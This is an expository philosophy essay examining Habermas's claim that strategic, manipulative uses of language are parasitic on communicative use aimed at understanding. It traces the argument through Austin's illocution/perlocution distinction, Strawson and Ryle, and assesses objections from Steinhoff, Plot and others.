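# Habermas's thesis that strategic language use is parasitic on communicative use

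## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist of the Frankfurt School, a tradition of critical thought about modern society. *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (NPR, 2026) calls *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) perhaps his best-known work, and *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) dates his mature thought from it. In that book, Habermas distinguishes two uses of language. In *strategic* use, a person speaks as a means to their own success, often to get something out of a hearer, such as a sale, a vote or a change of mood. In *communicative* use, a speaker puts something forward and seeks the hearer's free acceptance of it on the strength of reasons. Habermas's parasitism thesis is that language can be used strategically only because it has this more basic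 communicative use, which does not depend on strategic use in turn.

One of Habermas's own examples is a host who tells a story late in the evening to delay his guest's departure. The host could also tell the same story, in the same words, because he wants the guest to hear about something that happened to him on a journey. Habermas (1998) puts these two cases under different types of interaction in *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, an English collection that includes the relevant chapter of the 1981 book. On page 128 he lists telling a story, along with making a bet, giving a command and making a confession, among the things people do when they act communicatively. A few lines later he gives the host who wants to delay his guest as an example of deception, along with an officer who orders an attack so that his troops will rush into a trap.

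A recording of the two evenings might show no difference. On either evening, the guest could interrupt to say that no trains run on that line, or that he doubts the host was ever there. But when the host is playing for time, the guest can't accept or reject the host's real aim, because the host hasn't told him what it is.

### Austin's three acts

Habermas took the concepts he used to describe this difference from J. L. Austin, an English philosopher whose 1955 Harvard lectures were published after his death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin's central observation was that people do things in speaking. For example, someone who says "I resign" in the right circumstances has resigned.

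On pages 124 and 125, Habermas analyses a sentence in which a woman tells a friend that she has given notice to her firm. Austin would find three acts here. The woman performs a *locutionary act* by uttering a sentence with the content that she has given notice. She performs an *illocutionary act* by asserting this content, where she might instead have confessed it. If she means to frighten her friend by saying this and succeeds, she also performs a *perlocutionary act*. The word "hereby" gives a rough test for telling the last two apart. She could say "I hereby inform you that I have given notice", though it sounds stiff, but saying "I hereby frighten you" would not frighten anyone.

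The friend's alarm does not follow from the meaning of the sentence. A friend who had watched her suffer in the job might feel relief at the same assertion. Habermas adds the case of a man who warns her against giving notice. His warning may well make her uneasy, but if she suspects that he wishes her ill, it may strengthen her resolve to go.

Habermas requires more for illocutionary success than Austin does. Maeve Cooke, who edited *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, explains on page 7 that for Austin the force of an utterance lies in the attempt to get "uptake", which is roughly the hearer's recognition of what the speaker is doing. For Habermas, the woman's assertion succeeds only if her friend both understands it and accepts it as true. If the friend answers "You would never dare", she has understood the assertion, but it has still failed. This extra requirement does not by itself separate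 honest speakers from dishonest ones, since a liar needs to be believed just as much.

In the host's case, narrating is the illocutionary act and keeping the guest in his chair is the perlocutionary aim. In 1981 Habermas held that a speaker can pursue such an aim only while deceiving the hearer about it. This strong condition does not easily fit a guest who sees through the host, is touched and sits down again.

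### Acting for success and acting to reach understanding

Habermas wanted a theory of action rather than a classification of utterances like Austin's, so he went back to the sociologist Max Weber, who had judged the rationality of action mainly by how well a person's means serve his ends. Habermas found a second, less official scheme in Weber's writings, which sorts social actions by how they are coordinated. People's interests may happen to fit, as those of buyers and sellers do, or people may recognise a common norm. Habermas built his own classification on this second scheme, though he had already drawn the basic contrast in earlier work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Jürgen Habermas* describes his earlier division between "work", which included all action that selects efficient means, and "interaction", which meant communicative action.

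By 1981 Habermas distinguished three types of action. A person acts *instrumentally* when he follows technical rules to bring about a state of affairs he wants, as in splitting logs. A person acts *strategically* when he tries to influence someone else's decision. A bidder at an auction, for example, must anticipate rivals who are also anticipating him, and we assess his conduct by the rules of rational choice. Both types of action are oriented toward success, by which Habermas means a desired state of the world that the action can cause. People act *communicatively* when they coordinate their plans through acts of reaching understanding.

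Habermas holds that communicative actors pursue their own goals, as strategic actors do, but on the condition that they can harmonise their plans on the basis of a shared definition of the situation (p. 118). The contrast is therefore not between selfishness and altruism. Two neighbours who share a driveway may want incompatible things. They act communicatively if each makes his plan depend on what they can agree is true and fair. One of them acts strategically if he parks across the gate and waits for the other to give in.

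Habermas also holds that strategic and communicative action are distinct types of action, not two descriptions of the same action. He thinks that an action's type depends on the participants' attitudes, and that under suitable conditions they can tell intuitively which attitude they have. He defines communicative action as interaction in which all participants pursue only illocutionary aims with their speech acts (p. 129). If even one of them wants to produce a perlocutionary effect on another, the interaction is strategic.

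Taken literally, Habermas's definitions would class most sociable evenings as strategic, since a host may love his story and also hope that it keeps his guest a little longer. Habermas loosens the definitions later in the chapter. On pages 167 and 168 he allows that people who do not yet see a situation in the same way may have to hint, or indirectly let each other know things they cannot say outright, and that such strategic elements can belong to a communicative exchange as long as the whole exchange aims at understanding. He also allows that a speaker can deceive herself and only appear to act communicatively, so her intuitive knowledge of her own attitude cannot always settle whether she is acting strategically.

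The detaining host is an example of *concealed* strategic use, where the aim must stay hidden. In *open* strategic use the hearer can see the aim, as when someone makes a bare demand and has a penalty ready for refusal. Habermas's 1981 discussion relies heavily on the concealed kind. *Strategic actions according to Jürgen Habermas* (Filipiak 2017) discusses an objection from Karl-Otto Apel, the German philosopher whose work on the preconditions of communication was closest to Habermas's own. Apel argued that Habermas had neglected open strategic action, and so had not justified giving communicative action precedence over strategic action in general.

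### What a hearer can say yes or no to

For reasons to coordinate action, a speaker must offer the hearer something that reasons can count for or against. Habermas calls this a *validity claim* and holds that a speaker makes three with every communicative utterance.

In his example, a professor asks a seminar participant to bring her a glass of water. The participant can contest the *rightness* of the request, its fit with norms they both recognise, by objecting that she has no business treating him like an employee. He can contest her *truthfulness*, or sincerity, by saying that she only wants to make him look bad in front of the others. Or he can contest the *truth* of something she has taken for granted by pointing out that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends. Usually one claim is in the foreground. It is truth in assertions and predictions, rightness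 in promises and commands, and truthfulness in confessions and other disclosures of what a speaker feels or thinks. A hearer can still challenge the other two, which stay in the background.

Habermas distinguishes the truth of a statement from the speaker's truthfulness (p. 148), though the two seem easy to confuse because anyone who asserts something also presents himself as believing it. His example is a murderer who confesses. The man may mean what he says but get the facts wrong, or he may lie about what he knows and state the truth by accident. A judge with enough evidence could fault the truth of the confession without faulting the man's truthfulness, or the reverse.

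Rightness looks like the least universal claim, since an assertion about the weather does not obviously invoke any norm. Habermas replies that reports can be "out of place" and disclosures hurtful, and that this is no accident, because a person who asserts something also enters into a relation with the listener. This shows that norms can apply to assertions, but it is less clear that everyone who makes an assertion thereby claims to satisfy them. In 1996 Habermas himself made room for a weak form of communicative action that rests on truth and sincerity alone. He had already removed comprehensibility from the list, having counted it as a fourth claim in 1976 but treated it by 1981 as a precondition for raising the other three.

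Suppose a man promises to visit a friend tomorrow. Habermas separates three levels in the friend's reaction. The friend first understands what the man has said. He then takes a position on it, and a "yes" amounts to "I shall depend on it". Finally he acts accordingly, for example by staying in or buying food for two. Similarly, someone who accepts a prediction that rain will spoil the holiday agrees to plan with rain in mind. In each case the "yes" links one person's plans to another's without either pushing the other into anything.

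Habermas traces this power of a mere "yes" to a warranty the speaker offers (p. 136). By raising a claim, she undertakes to back it with convincing reasons if the hearer asks for them. He responds to this guarantee rather than to the truth or rightness of what she says, even if he never asks for the reasons. Habermas models validity claims on legal claims, which people often settle on the strength of a case that never goes to court. Sincerity is a partial exception, because no argument can prove that a speaker means what she says, and her hearer has to watch whether her later conduct fits her words.

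When a hearer rejects a claim, the speaker can argue for it, break off, or switch to strategic action and try to get what she wants by other means. A demand backed by a penalty can also coordinate people's conduct, but the hearer then yields to what Habermas calls a claim to power, and his reason for yielding is the penalty rather than the demand itself.

Habermas connects this to a theory of meaning. On his view, a hearer understands an utterance when he knows what would make it acceptable, so he must know what sort of reasons the speaker could give for it. Cooke illustrates the point with an airline steward who asks a passenger to stop smoking. The passenger understands the request if he can work out that the steward might appeal to the airline's regulations or to the discomfort of other passengers. He would be baffled if the steward appealed to the rain outside. This account of understanding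 is controversial, and much of Habermas's argument depends on it. If nobody can understand speech without grasping how speakers justify what they say, then even a swindler depends on hearers who have that grasp.

An ambiguity in *Verständigung*, Habermas's term for what speaker and hearer achieve, affects his whole account. The word can mean that two people understand an expression in the same way or that they agree about the matter. Habermas admitted the ambiguity. According to a note by Cooke on page 19, he used the word interchangeably with *Einverständnis*, which means agreement in the strict sense, until he separated the two in a 1996 essay. The parasitism thesis is much bolder if *Verständigung* means agreement. Few people would deny that a swindler has to make himself intelligible, but it is a substantial philosophical claim that swindling depends on a practice in which people try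 to reach agreement.

### The thesis and its purpose

Habermas introduces the thesis in his 1981 book to solve a problem. He wanted to explain communicative action using the speech act as his model, in which one person makes an utterance and another says yes or no to it. But he saw that much talk does not fit this model. On page 121 of *On the Pragmatics of Communication* he speaks of "countless" cases in which one person steers another indirectly, by giving signals that lead the other to the intended conclusion, or manipulates the other into behaving as desired. He concedes that such cases seem to make speech acts less useful as a model for reaching understanding.

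On page 122, Habermas says his argument depends on showing that language use oriented toward reaching understanding is the "original mode" of language use and that the instrumental use of language is "parasitic" on it. Under instrumental use he includes reaching understanding indirectly, giving someone to understand something, and letting something be understood. He thus presents the thesis as something he must prove, and in the next sentence he says that Austin's distinction between illocutions and perlocutions proves it. Very roughly, the idea is that nobody can use an assertion or a promise to influence a hearer unless it first works as an assertion or a promise.

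The older English translation, which Filipiak quotes, puts the instrumental use of language last in a list of parasitic things, after indirect understanding and letting something be understood, while the 1998 version makes it the heading that covers them all. In both versions, the parasitic category includes much that is innocent. A woman who glances at the clock so that her visitors will realise how late it is lets something be understood, so what she does counts as parasitic, as does a confidence trickster's deception.

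Habermas was responding to a rival theory from the philosopher Paul Grice and his successors, who explained meaning by speakers' intentions. On their theory, to mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce some response in a hearer by getting him to recognise that intention. Communication is then one more way of affecting other people, and the idea of reaching understanding comes in later, if at all. Habermas objects on page 107 that Grice's school mistakes a derivative way of reaching understanding, which people resort to when they cannot do so directly, for the original one. The parasitism thesis reverses that order. It also fits his claim on page 120, which readers have often found extravagant, that reaching understanding is the "inherent telos" of human language, meaning the end that belongs to it by nature. He immediately adds that language is not related to understanding as a means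 is to an end.

The thesis matters more broadly for Habermas's theory of society. He thinks that communicative action is the fundamental type of social action, and that societies hold together largely because people raise claims, accept them and then stand by what they have accepted. In her introduction, Cooke contrasts this view with models that take strategically acting individuals as basic, such as those of decision theory and game theory. The view is also meant to provide a standard for criticism. If people cannot talk to one another without making claims that they would have to defend with reasons, then a critic who objects that an arrangement could not survive such a defence is holding its supporters to something they already presuppose whenever they speak.

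If manipulative speech does not depend on communicative speech, then seeking acceptance through reasons is only one of the things people do with words, and a critic who appeals to it has picked out one practice among several. Cooke similarly argues (p. 15) that if Habermas had simply ignored strategic and fictional speech, his demonstration that everyday speech has a built-in connection with validity would be "seriously limited". Habermas therefore needs to show that strategic use depends on communicative use and not the reverse.

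Even a successful proof of the thesis would not give Habermas everything he wants from it. It would show that people could not manipulate one another with words unless they also used words communicatively, but not that agreement is the main thing holding a society together. Markets coordinate strangers largely through their interests, as Habermas learned from Weber, and they might do so to any extent even among people whose language was fundamentally communicative. The thesis can remove a counterexample to his social theory, but the rest of that theory needs other support.

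Habermas held some version of the idea for at least twenty years. In his 1976 essay "What Is Universal Pragmatics?", he assumed, and said he would not demonstrate, that conflict, competition and strategic action in general derive from action oriented toward reaching understanding. He made the corresponding claim about language in 1981, with Austin's distinction as its proof. He later argued, for separate reasons, that fictional and figurative speech are parasitic too. After critics attacked his reading of Austin, he modified it in essays of 1986, 1988 and 1996, but Cooke reports that he continued to insist that the strategic use of language is parasitic on the communicative use.

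## What "parasitic" can mean

Habermas meant different things by "parasitic" at different times. In 1981 he argued that a speaker cannot steer a hearer with words the hearer fails to understand. In a 1988 essay he called concealed strategic use parasitic because it works only if at least one of the people involved assumes that they are using language to reach understanding. In 1996 he wrote that people who deal with one another strategically rely on knowledge of their common language that they acquired by acting communicatively. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

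Speech act theorists used the word "parasitic" before Habermas did. Halion explains in *Parasitic Speech Acts* that Austin and his successor John Searle counted the speech of actors, novelists and poets as parasitic on normal speech. An actor who says "I order you to return to barracks" in a play commands nobody, and the audience could hardly follow him without knowing how people give orders outside the theatre.

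Strategic use might depend on communicative use through comprehension, pretence, learning, upkeep or conceptual priority. Habermas needs the dependence to run one way, because if each use needed the other, neither would be more basic. It also matters whether the dependence is conceptual, so that strategic use without communicative use would be a contradiction, or merely causal, so that communicative use happens to produce or sustain strategic use.

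### Comprehension

Strategic use depends on *comprehension* if a trick works only when the hearer understands the words. Habermas's treacherous officer can send his troops into the trap only if they understand "attack", since they would avoid it if they mistook the order for a retreat.

A loyal officer needs his troops to understand him just as much, so strategic and communicative use both depend on understanding. This does not show that strategic use depends on communicative use. To establish that priority, Habermas has to rely on his theory of meaning, on which understanding an order already involves knowing how a speaker could justify it.

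The dependence is conceptual, but only because of how one has to state it. Steinhoff (2009) points out in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas* (p. 57) that if a speaker wants to influence someone by way of that person's understanding, it follows from the meaning of the terms that the person must understand. Without the qualification "by way of that person's understanding", the claim is false. Someone who shouts aggressively in a foreign language can intimidate a person who doesn't know a word of it, perhaps all the more because that person doesn't understand. A defender of Habermas can answer that the shouter is not really using language, since a barking dog would have had the same effect. This seems to me a fair description of the shouting, but it means that no case could refute the claim, because any success without understanding doesn't count as a use of language.

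### Pretence

Strategic use depends on *pretence* if the speaker must appear sincere. In his 1988 essay, Habermas imagines a man who asks someone to give money to a third person. The man knows the money will help prepare a burglary and assumes his hearer would disapprove. His request works only if she thinks it is an ordinary one, much as a forged banknote works only if the shopkeeper thinks it is genuine.

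In *Dilemmas*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1954) used the comparison with money against sceptics who reason that because our senses sometimes deceive us, they may always do so. He imagines a country without coinage. Forgers there could make decorated discs of brass or lead, but the discs would not be false coins. In a country that does have coins, the forgers may be so good that a citizen suspects every coin he receives, but he still cannot suppose that all coins are counterfeit, because there has to be an answer to the question "Counterfeits of what?" Ryle extends the point to testimony. A judge who has heard many dishonest witnesses may expect today's to be dishonest too, but even to consider whether a witness is lying, he must consider what the honest thing to say would be.

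This dependence runs one way, though Ryle slightly obscures this by adding that ice could not be thin if it could not be thick, since thick and thin depend on each other equally. If sincerity and lying were related only as opposites, sincere speech would depend on lying as much as lying depends on it. The money case differs because the forger copies the mint, not vice versa. A country can have coins without forgers, and likewise people could speak sincerely even if nobody had ever thought of lying.

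It is less clear that the genuine thing has to exist. Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, argued against the principle that a word means something only if its opposite also applies. Suppose art historians discovered that Vermeer painted none of the pictures attributed to him. "Genuine Vermeer" would then apply to nothing, but people would still understand it, because they know the difference between genuine and false things from many other cases. Grant left deliberate fakes out of his example, since Ryle's question does arise for those.

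A lie is more like a deliberate fake than a misattributed painting, so Habermas can put Ryle's question to the liar. But the thing faked need not exist. A swindler could print banknotes for a country he has made up and pass them to a tourist, who only needs to know what banknotes are and believe that this country issues them. The trick depends on the tourist's idea of money, which he probably got from real money elsewhere. Similarly, a lie strictly requires only that the hearer can think of a sincere speaker. To show that sincere speech is conceptually prior, one would need a separate argument that nobody could have this idea without a practice of sincere speech.

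Steinhoff makes a related objection on pages 57 and 58. A speaker who only pretends to offer arguments exploits his audience's belief that he is arguing with them, and a belief is not a use of language. Honest speakers rely on the same belief, so Steinhoff sees no priority for communicative use here. He notices that the deceiver's audience mistakes his speech for another kind, while the honest speaker's audience is right about what he is doing, but he thinks this makes no difference. I think it does, because the deceiver has to model his conduct on what a sincere speaker would do, while a sincere speaker does not have to model hers on a deceiver's. Steinhoff is still right that no communicative use has to occur in the exchange itself.

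Not all strategic language use depends on pretence. Steinhoff mentions seduction, in which the other person may see through the manipulation and give in anyway, and Habermas himself treats a bank robber's "Hands up!" as openly strategic. So pretence can at most explain why concealed strategic use is parasitic.

### Learning and upkeep

Strategic use depends on communicative use for *learning* if people can acquire it only after the communicative use. On this view, a child could not say he is thirsty to put off bedtime until he had learned to tell his parents sincerely that he was thirsty. The dependence would run one way, but it would be a causal fact about how children develop. It would not hold for the word "thirsty" if a child first learned the word as a way of bringing his parents back into the room. Steinhoff doubts the general claim, and he quotes Habermas's own concession that children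 first learn demands as simple imperatives backed by sanctions.

Even if everyone learned one use of language before the other, that would not show that the first is conceptually prior. The order of learning can be the reverse of the conceptual order. Children say "grandma" long before they know that a grandmother is a parent's mother, though the concept of a grandmother depends on the concept of a mother.

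Strategic use depends on *upkeep* if the practice it exploits would collapse once everyone exploited it. Immanuel Kant gave the classic case in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man who needs money borrows it by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant argues that if everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them, and the man could no longer get his loan this way.

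False promises depend on sincere ones, but people could make sincere promises even if nobody lied. Kant's readers disagree about whether this dependence is conceptual. If a promise is by definition something people can rely on, then it follows logically that a world in which everyone promises falsely has no promises. On an everyday reading, lenders stop lending because they have been cheated. That is a causal process, which could take a long time or stop halfway, with lenders trusting only their relatives.

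The causal claim would be false if people in some society went on lending against promises even though every borrower defaulted when it suited him. This is hard to imagine if lenders have only the borrower's word. It is easier to imagine if they can send in the bailiffs, but then borrowers do repay, out of fear. I think this seriously limits how far the appeal to upkeep can support Habermas's thesis. Lending survives as long as people keep their promises, whatever their reasons, while his definition of communicative action depends on the participants' attitudes. Debtors who repay only out of fear could therefore sustain the practice of promising without anyone seeking free agreement.

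The fact that a practice would collapse if everyone exploited it also does not make the restrained version conceptually prior to the exploitative one. A fishery fails if every boat takes all it can, but the first people to fish a lake could have overfished it from the start.

### Conceptual priority

Communicative use is *conceptually prior* to strategic use if nothing could count as a strategic use of language unless there were communicative use. Sworn testimony is conceptually prior to perjury in the same way. Nothing could count as perjury unless there were such a thing as testifying under oath, but a court in which every witness told the truth would have testimony without perjury, so the dependence is one-way.

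A coherent description of an exception is enough to refute a claim of conceptual priority. Suppose someone could describe, without contradiction, a language whose speakers had only ever used it to influence one another for their own ends. Communicative use would then not be conceptually prior, even if no such people ever lived and every known child learned to speak from sincere parents. Evidence that communities of liars always fall silent within a generation would support upkeep, but it wouldn't establish conceptual priority, because it would leave open whether what they did before falling silent was speech.

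The perjury case also shows a gap that any proof would have to close. Perjury depends on testimony, but a witness may tell the truth only because he is afraid of prison. So perjury presupposes a kind of act that people can perform without seeking anyone's free acceptance based on reasons. The same is true of lies, which presuppose assertions, and false promises, which presuppose promises. Habermas hopes to get from Austin roughly the argument that strategic speakers must use assertions and promises. That argument would still have to show that assertions and promises in turn depend on communicative use.

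### Eating, imitation and surgery

Steinhoff objects that the reasoning behind the parasitism thesis would also make communicative speech parasitic on purposive action, meaning action undertaken to bring about a result. On page 59 he supposes for the sake of argument that people must have taken part in communicative exchanges, perhaps while learning to speak, before they can speak strategically. But they must also have eaten, since they have to stay alive to speak, and eating is a purposive activity that does not depend on speech. Steinhoff replies similarly to Habermas's view that only communicative action can achieve what Habermas calls the symbolic reproduction of society, roughly the handing on of its culture, norms and identities. He says that no society can do this without feeding itself, whereas a boy who grows up among wolves can stay alive without symbolic reproduction.

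The best reply is that depending on a general precondition differs from depending on what one is imitating. People have to eat in order to tell the truth, lie or do algebra, but because eating is needed for all of these, nobody would mention food in explaining what any of them is. A patient on a drip could still make a promise. But we cannot explain what a liar is doing without mentioning sincere assertion, because he is trying to pass off his utterance as one. Halion says more generally that a pretence comes logically after some real case of the act that the pretender imitates.

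I find this convincing as an answer to the eating argument, but it helps Habermas only where there is imitation. The robber who shouts "Hands up!" with a loaded gun is not pretending to do anything else. Habermas says that threats get their meaning from other contexts, in which people use the same sentences to reach understanding. But this amounts to saying that the robber and the cashier need a common language. Honest speakers need one too, so this brings us back to comprehension and learning.

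The act a speaker imitates may also be strategic. A robber with an empty gun is pretending to threaten, and a real threat is already a strategic act. Halion's own view fits this case well. He accepts the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's point that no speech act is normal in an absolute sense, because people can always take an utterance into a new context, but he still allows that one act can be the host of another. A speech act is then non-parasitic only relative to some parasite. The real threat is host to the bluff, but it doesn't follow that the threat is communicative, or that tracing such relations back would lead to a single original use of language.

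Steinhoff also argues that communicative use would not rank above strategic use just because strategic use depends on it. Habermas had described strategic use as the "subsumption" of speech acts under the conditions of action oriented toward success. On page 56 Steinhoff compares this to heart surgery, where the surgeon relies on other people to anaesthetise the patient, disinfect the scalpels and mop his forehead. Heart surgery subsumes all these activities under its own aim and cannot do without some of them, but nobody infers that mopping foreheads ranks above heart surgery. If anything, he argues, the subsuming activity ranks higher, because it supplies the standard for judging the others.

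The analogy is loose, since a surgeon could operate without having their forehead mopped and does not imitate the person who mops it. But strict conceptual priority does not imply higher rank either. Nothing could count as a cure unless there were illnesses, and this does not make illness better than a cure.

Steinhoff also applies the idea of subsumption to Habermas's concession that communicative exchanges may contain hints (pp. 59–60). If a kind of speech is parasitic on whatever it subsumes, then exchanges that begin with hints are parasitic on hinting. Habermas would answer that the exchange as a whole still aims at understanding. That may be a good reason to call it communicative, but then subsumption cannot decide which use is original.

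Dependence does not make communicative use more rational either. A forger depends on the mint, but he may still profit if his notes are good. Similarly, a liar would lose if promising collapsed, but this gives him no reason to stop, because he knows that his one false promise will not cause the collapse. Steinhoff raises this free-rider problem on page 54: a person can rationally agree to a norm, and even campaign for it, and still find it rational to break it occasionally when that serves his interests.

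To get a moral conclusion, Kant had to add that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to act on. Someone who rejects this can still accept everything he says about the collapse of promising. We could instead add a principle of fairness, that people should not profit from the restraint of others while exercising none themselves, but this is also an extra moral premise. Such a premise is still needed if the dependence is conceptual, since the fact that perjury presupposes testimony does not give a witness a reason not to commit it. Steinhoff describes a bank robber who can explain why robbing banks is wrong, believes the explanation, and robs one anyway, with a bad conscience but no doubts about his rationality. To show that this man is irrational, Habermas would have to show that his moral reasons outweigh his reasons for wanting the money.

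## The argument from illocution and perlocution

Habermas's 1981 proof of the parasitism thesis takes up about eight pages of *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (pp. 122–129). He never lists its steps, and its main statement, on page 126, comes in the middle of a discussion of how Austin's two kinds of act differ. In order, the steps are roughly these:

1. A speaker who says something in order to produce a perlocutionary effect, such as fright or doubt, is using language strategically.
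2. She can influence a hearer in this way only if what she says is fit to achieve an illocutionary aim, such as having him accept an assertion as true.
3. We can explain what it is to achieve an illocutionary aim without mentioning success in purposive action.
4. To achieve an illocutionary aim is to reach an understanding with the hearer.
5. Therefore the strategic use of language derives from the use oriented toward reaching understanding, and not the reverse.

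Premise 2 makes the strategic speaker dependent on illocutionary acts. Premise 3 makes this dependence one-way. If we had to mention getting results to explain what an assertion is, neither use would be more basic. Premise 4 connects illocutionary acts with communicative use. Without it, Habermas would have shown only that liars need assertions, and the witness who fears prison makes assertions too.

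Habermas supports premise 2 by saying that a speaker could not get a hearer to behave as she wished if he did not understand her. This is a reason to think that she needs to be intelligible, but not yet that she needs illocutionary success, which for Habermas also requires the hearer's acceptance. For premise 3 he argues that speech acts do not always serve strategic purposes, so it must be possible to explain linguistic communication without referring to purposive activity. That does not follow, because some kitchen knives hang on walls as ornaments and never cut anything, yet nobody could explain what a kitchen knife is without mentioning cutting. Habermas therefore has to show that illocutionary aims differ in kind from speakers' other aims, and he relies on four criteria to do this.

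### Four ways to tell the aims apart

The criteria come from a long dispute over Austin's distinction between illocutionary and perlocutionary acts. Habermas tests them on four sentences about the woman who has given notice. Two report illocutionary acts, her assertion and her friend's warning, and two report effects, his fright and her unease.

One criterion is how the hearer learns the speaker's aim. If the friend understands "I have given notice", he knows that she wants him to take this as information. Habermas calls speech acts "self-identifying" for this reason. The friend can only guess from the context that she also wants to frighten him, much as someone who sees an acquaintance hurrying along the street cannot tell the reason from the hurry itself.

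Another criterion is what we can infer from a description of the act. If we know only that she asserted to him that she had given notice, we know what would count as illocutionary success. Likewise, his warning succeeds if she understands it and accepts it as true or right, depending on whether he is predicting trouble or appealing to her conscience. We can't infer from either description whether anyone will feel frightened or uneasy. Habermas adds that if she accepts the warning and stays with the firm, her staying is not a perlocutionary effect, because she is meeting an obligation she took on by accepting it. So a speaker can intentionally change what a hearer does while still acting communicatively, provided the change comes about through the hearer's agreement.

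Austin held that conventions connect an utterance with its illocutionary success, whereas its perlocutionary effects depend on circumstances. Habermas notices that his own sentence about the warning is a problem for this view, because the meaning of "warn" does exclude some effects. Only a person who takes a warning seriously is likely to feel uneasy, and only one who does not is likely to feel reassured. Habermas answers that the two connections still differ in kind. Someone who accepts a command or an admission thereby declares herself ready to act in certain ways, whereas unease is a state that may or may not follow.

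The remaining criterion, which Habermas credits to P. F. Strawson, is whether the speaker can be open about her aim. She can achieve an illocutionary aim only if she expresses it, and a perlocutionary aim only if she does not let it be known. On page 126 Habermas points to verbs such as "offend", "mislead" and "humiliate", which fail the "hereby" test.

Habermas treats this criterion as another consequence of self-identification, but it adds something to the others. Under those, perlocutionary aims lie outside the meaning of the words, yet a speaker may still be willing to state such an aim in the next sentence. The woman might say that she has given notice and hopes this frightens her friend, because he ought to be leaving too.

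### Can a speaker admit a perlocutionary aim?

Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, objected to Austin's view that every illocutionary act conforms to a convention. Some do, such as a verdict, which requires a jury, a court and the proper moment. But someone who tells a skater that the ice over there is very thin has warned him, and the warning depends on no convention beyond those that give the words their meaning. Likewise, "Don't go" can be an entreaty even if the speaker doesn't kneel or follow any other set form.

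Strawson explained such cases by adapting Grice's account of meaning. He thought communication required more than wanting the hearer to recognise one's intention, and he gave a counterexample. A man wants someone to believe something, so he arranges convincing-looking evidence for it, knowing that the other person is watching. The watcher does not realise that the man knows this. He does not take the evidence as genuine, but he reasons that the man would hardly want him to believe the thing unless it were true, and so he believes it, as the man intended. Grice's conditions all hold, but the man has not told the watcher anything, because he has not let the watcher see that he wanted his intention recognised. Strawson concluded that a speaker who communicates must be open about this as well. He held that illocutionary intentions have "essential avowability", meaning that a speaker can always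 own up to them.

The claim that a speaker can admit all her illocutionary aims implies that an aim she cannot admit is not illocutionary. It does not imply that she cannot admit aims that are not illocutionary. Similarly, all licensed drivers are adults, but not everyone without a licence is a child.

Some of Strawson's examples do fit Habermas's version. A person who insinuates something wants the audience to suspect, but only suspect, what he is doing. A person who shows off may well cause disgust if the audience notices that he is trying to impress. But Strawson also discussed the ordinary case in which someone informs another person of a fact in order to change his conduct. He said this further purpose is not part of the illocutionary act, because the speaker does not intend to achieve it through the hearer's recognition of it. He did not say that recognition would defeat the purpose.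 For example, a host who wants his guest to catch the last train can tell him when it leaves and add that he would like him to be on it, without defeating that purpose.

Open persuasion shows why Habermas's evidence from verbs is weak. A barrister may tell a jury at the outset that she is going to convince them that her client was in Leeds that night. She is open about her aim, yet "I hereby convince you" would achieve nothing, and Strawson listed convincing among the perlocutionary acts that have no such formula. The formula fails because convincing also depends on the jury, and she cannot do their part by announcing it. Habermas could reply that she wants only what any honest speaker wants, acceptance of her claims for good reasons, so her aim is illocutionary after all. This fairly describes a barrister who relies on evidence, but it makes convincing illocutionary, whereas Austin classed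 it as perlocutionary.

He could not describe seduction in this way. In the case Steinhoff mentions, the person who sees through the seducer and gives in anyway has not been deceived and need not have accepted any argument. The seducer's aim is strategic but not hidden.

Consolation is an even harder case for Habermas. Suppose a man sits down beside a grieving friend, tells her that he has come to cheer her up, and talks about the school they both went to. She knows what he is doing, and she feels better. Her feeling better does not follow from the meaning of his stories, and no convention connects the two, so the first three criteria make it a perlocutionary effect, even though he admitted his aim before he began.

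Habermas could draw a reply from a footnote in Strawson's paper. Someone might try to impress a person with his effrontery, intending that person to recognise the attempt and be impressed partly for that reason. Strawson says that this speaker is no longer merely trying to impress but is inviting the other to be impressed, which gives his act an illocutionary character. Habermas might say that every perlocutionary aim becomes such an invitation once the speaker admits it. In Strawson's example, however, the hearer's recognition has to be part of what impresses her, whereas the grieving friend may cheer up only because the stories are funny.

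The concealment condition therefore does not hold for all perlocutionary aims, only for those that disclosure would defeat, such as the officer's aim of sending his troops into a trap. Habermas can give up the general claim without changing premises 2, 3 or 4, none of which mentions concealment. But the man who consoles his friend does not seem to be acting strategically, which also casts doubt on premise 1.

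### Harmless effects

Plot (2009), in *Communicative Action's Democratic Deficit*, makes this objection to premise 1. Habermas's examples of perlocutionary effects are frightening, causing unease, plunging into doubt, misleading, offending, infuriating and humiliating. Austin's category is much wider, and Plot adds effects that Habermas leaves out, such as encouraging, consoling, giving hope and instilling confidence. Plot accuses Habermas of choosing his examples strategically, holding back information to get a result, as Habermas says perlocutionary speakers do.

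The accusation of bad faith goes further than the evidence, but the selection does affect the argument. On page 128 Habermas says that in communicative action, when a hearer might take a side effect for an intended one, the speaker hurries to explain, deny or apologise so that the hearer won't feel deceived. This is true of fright, since people do say "I didn't mean to scare you", but nobody needs to say "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to encourage you". Once encouragement is on the list, speakers seem to issue denials because an effect is unwelcome, not because it is perlocutionary.

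The French philosopher Sébastien Roman (2016), in *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin*, also argues that Habermas altered Austin's distinction while claiming to complete it. Roman says that for Austin a perlocutionary effect need not be intended, and a person can convince or deter someone in the service of a cause rather than for private advantage. Neither point by itself does much to weaken Habermas's argument. He sets aside unforeseen side effects as perlocutionary only in a trivial sense (p. 123). His concept of success covers any state of the world that a speaker wants to bring about, so a doctor who exaggerates a scan result to frighten a patient out of smoking acts strategically, however kind her motive. The man who consoles his friend is a better counterexample than the doctor, because he misleads nobody and would stop if she asked him to.

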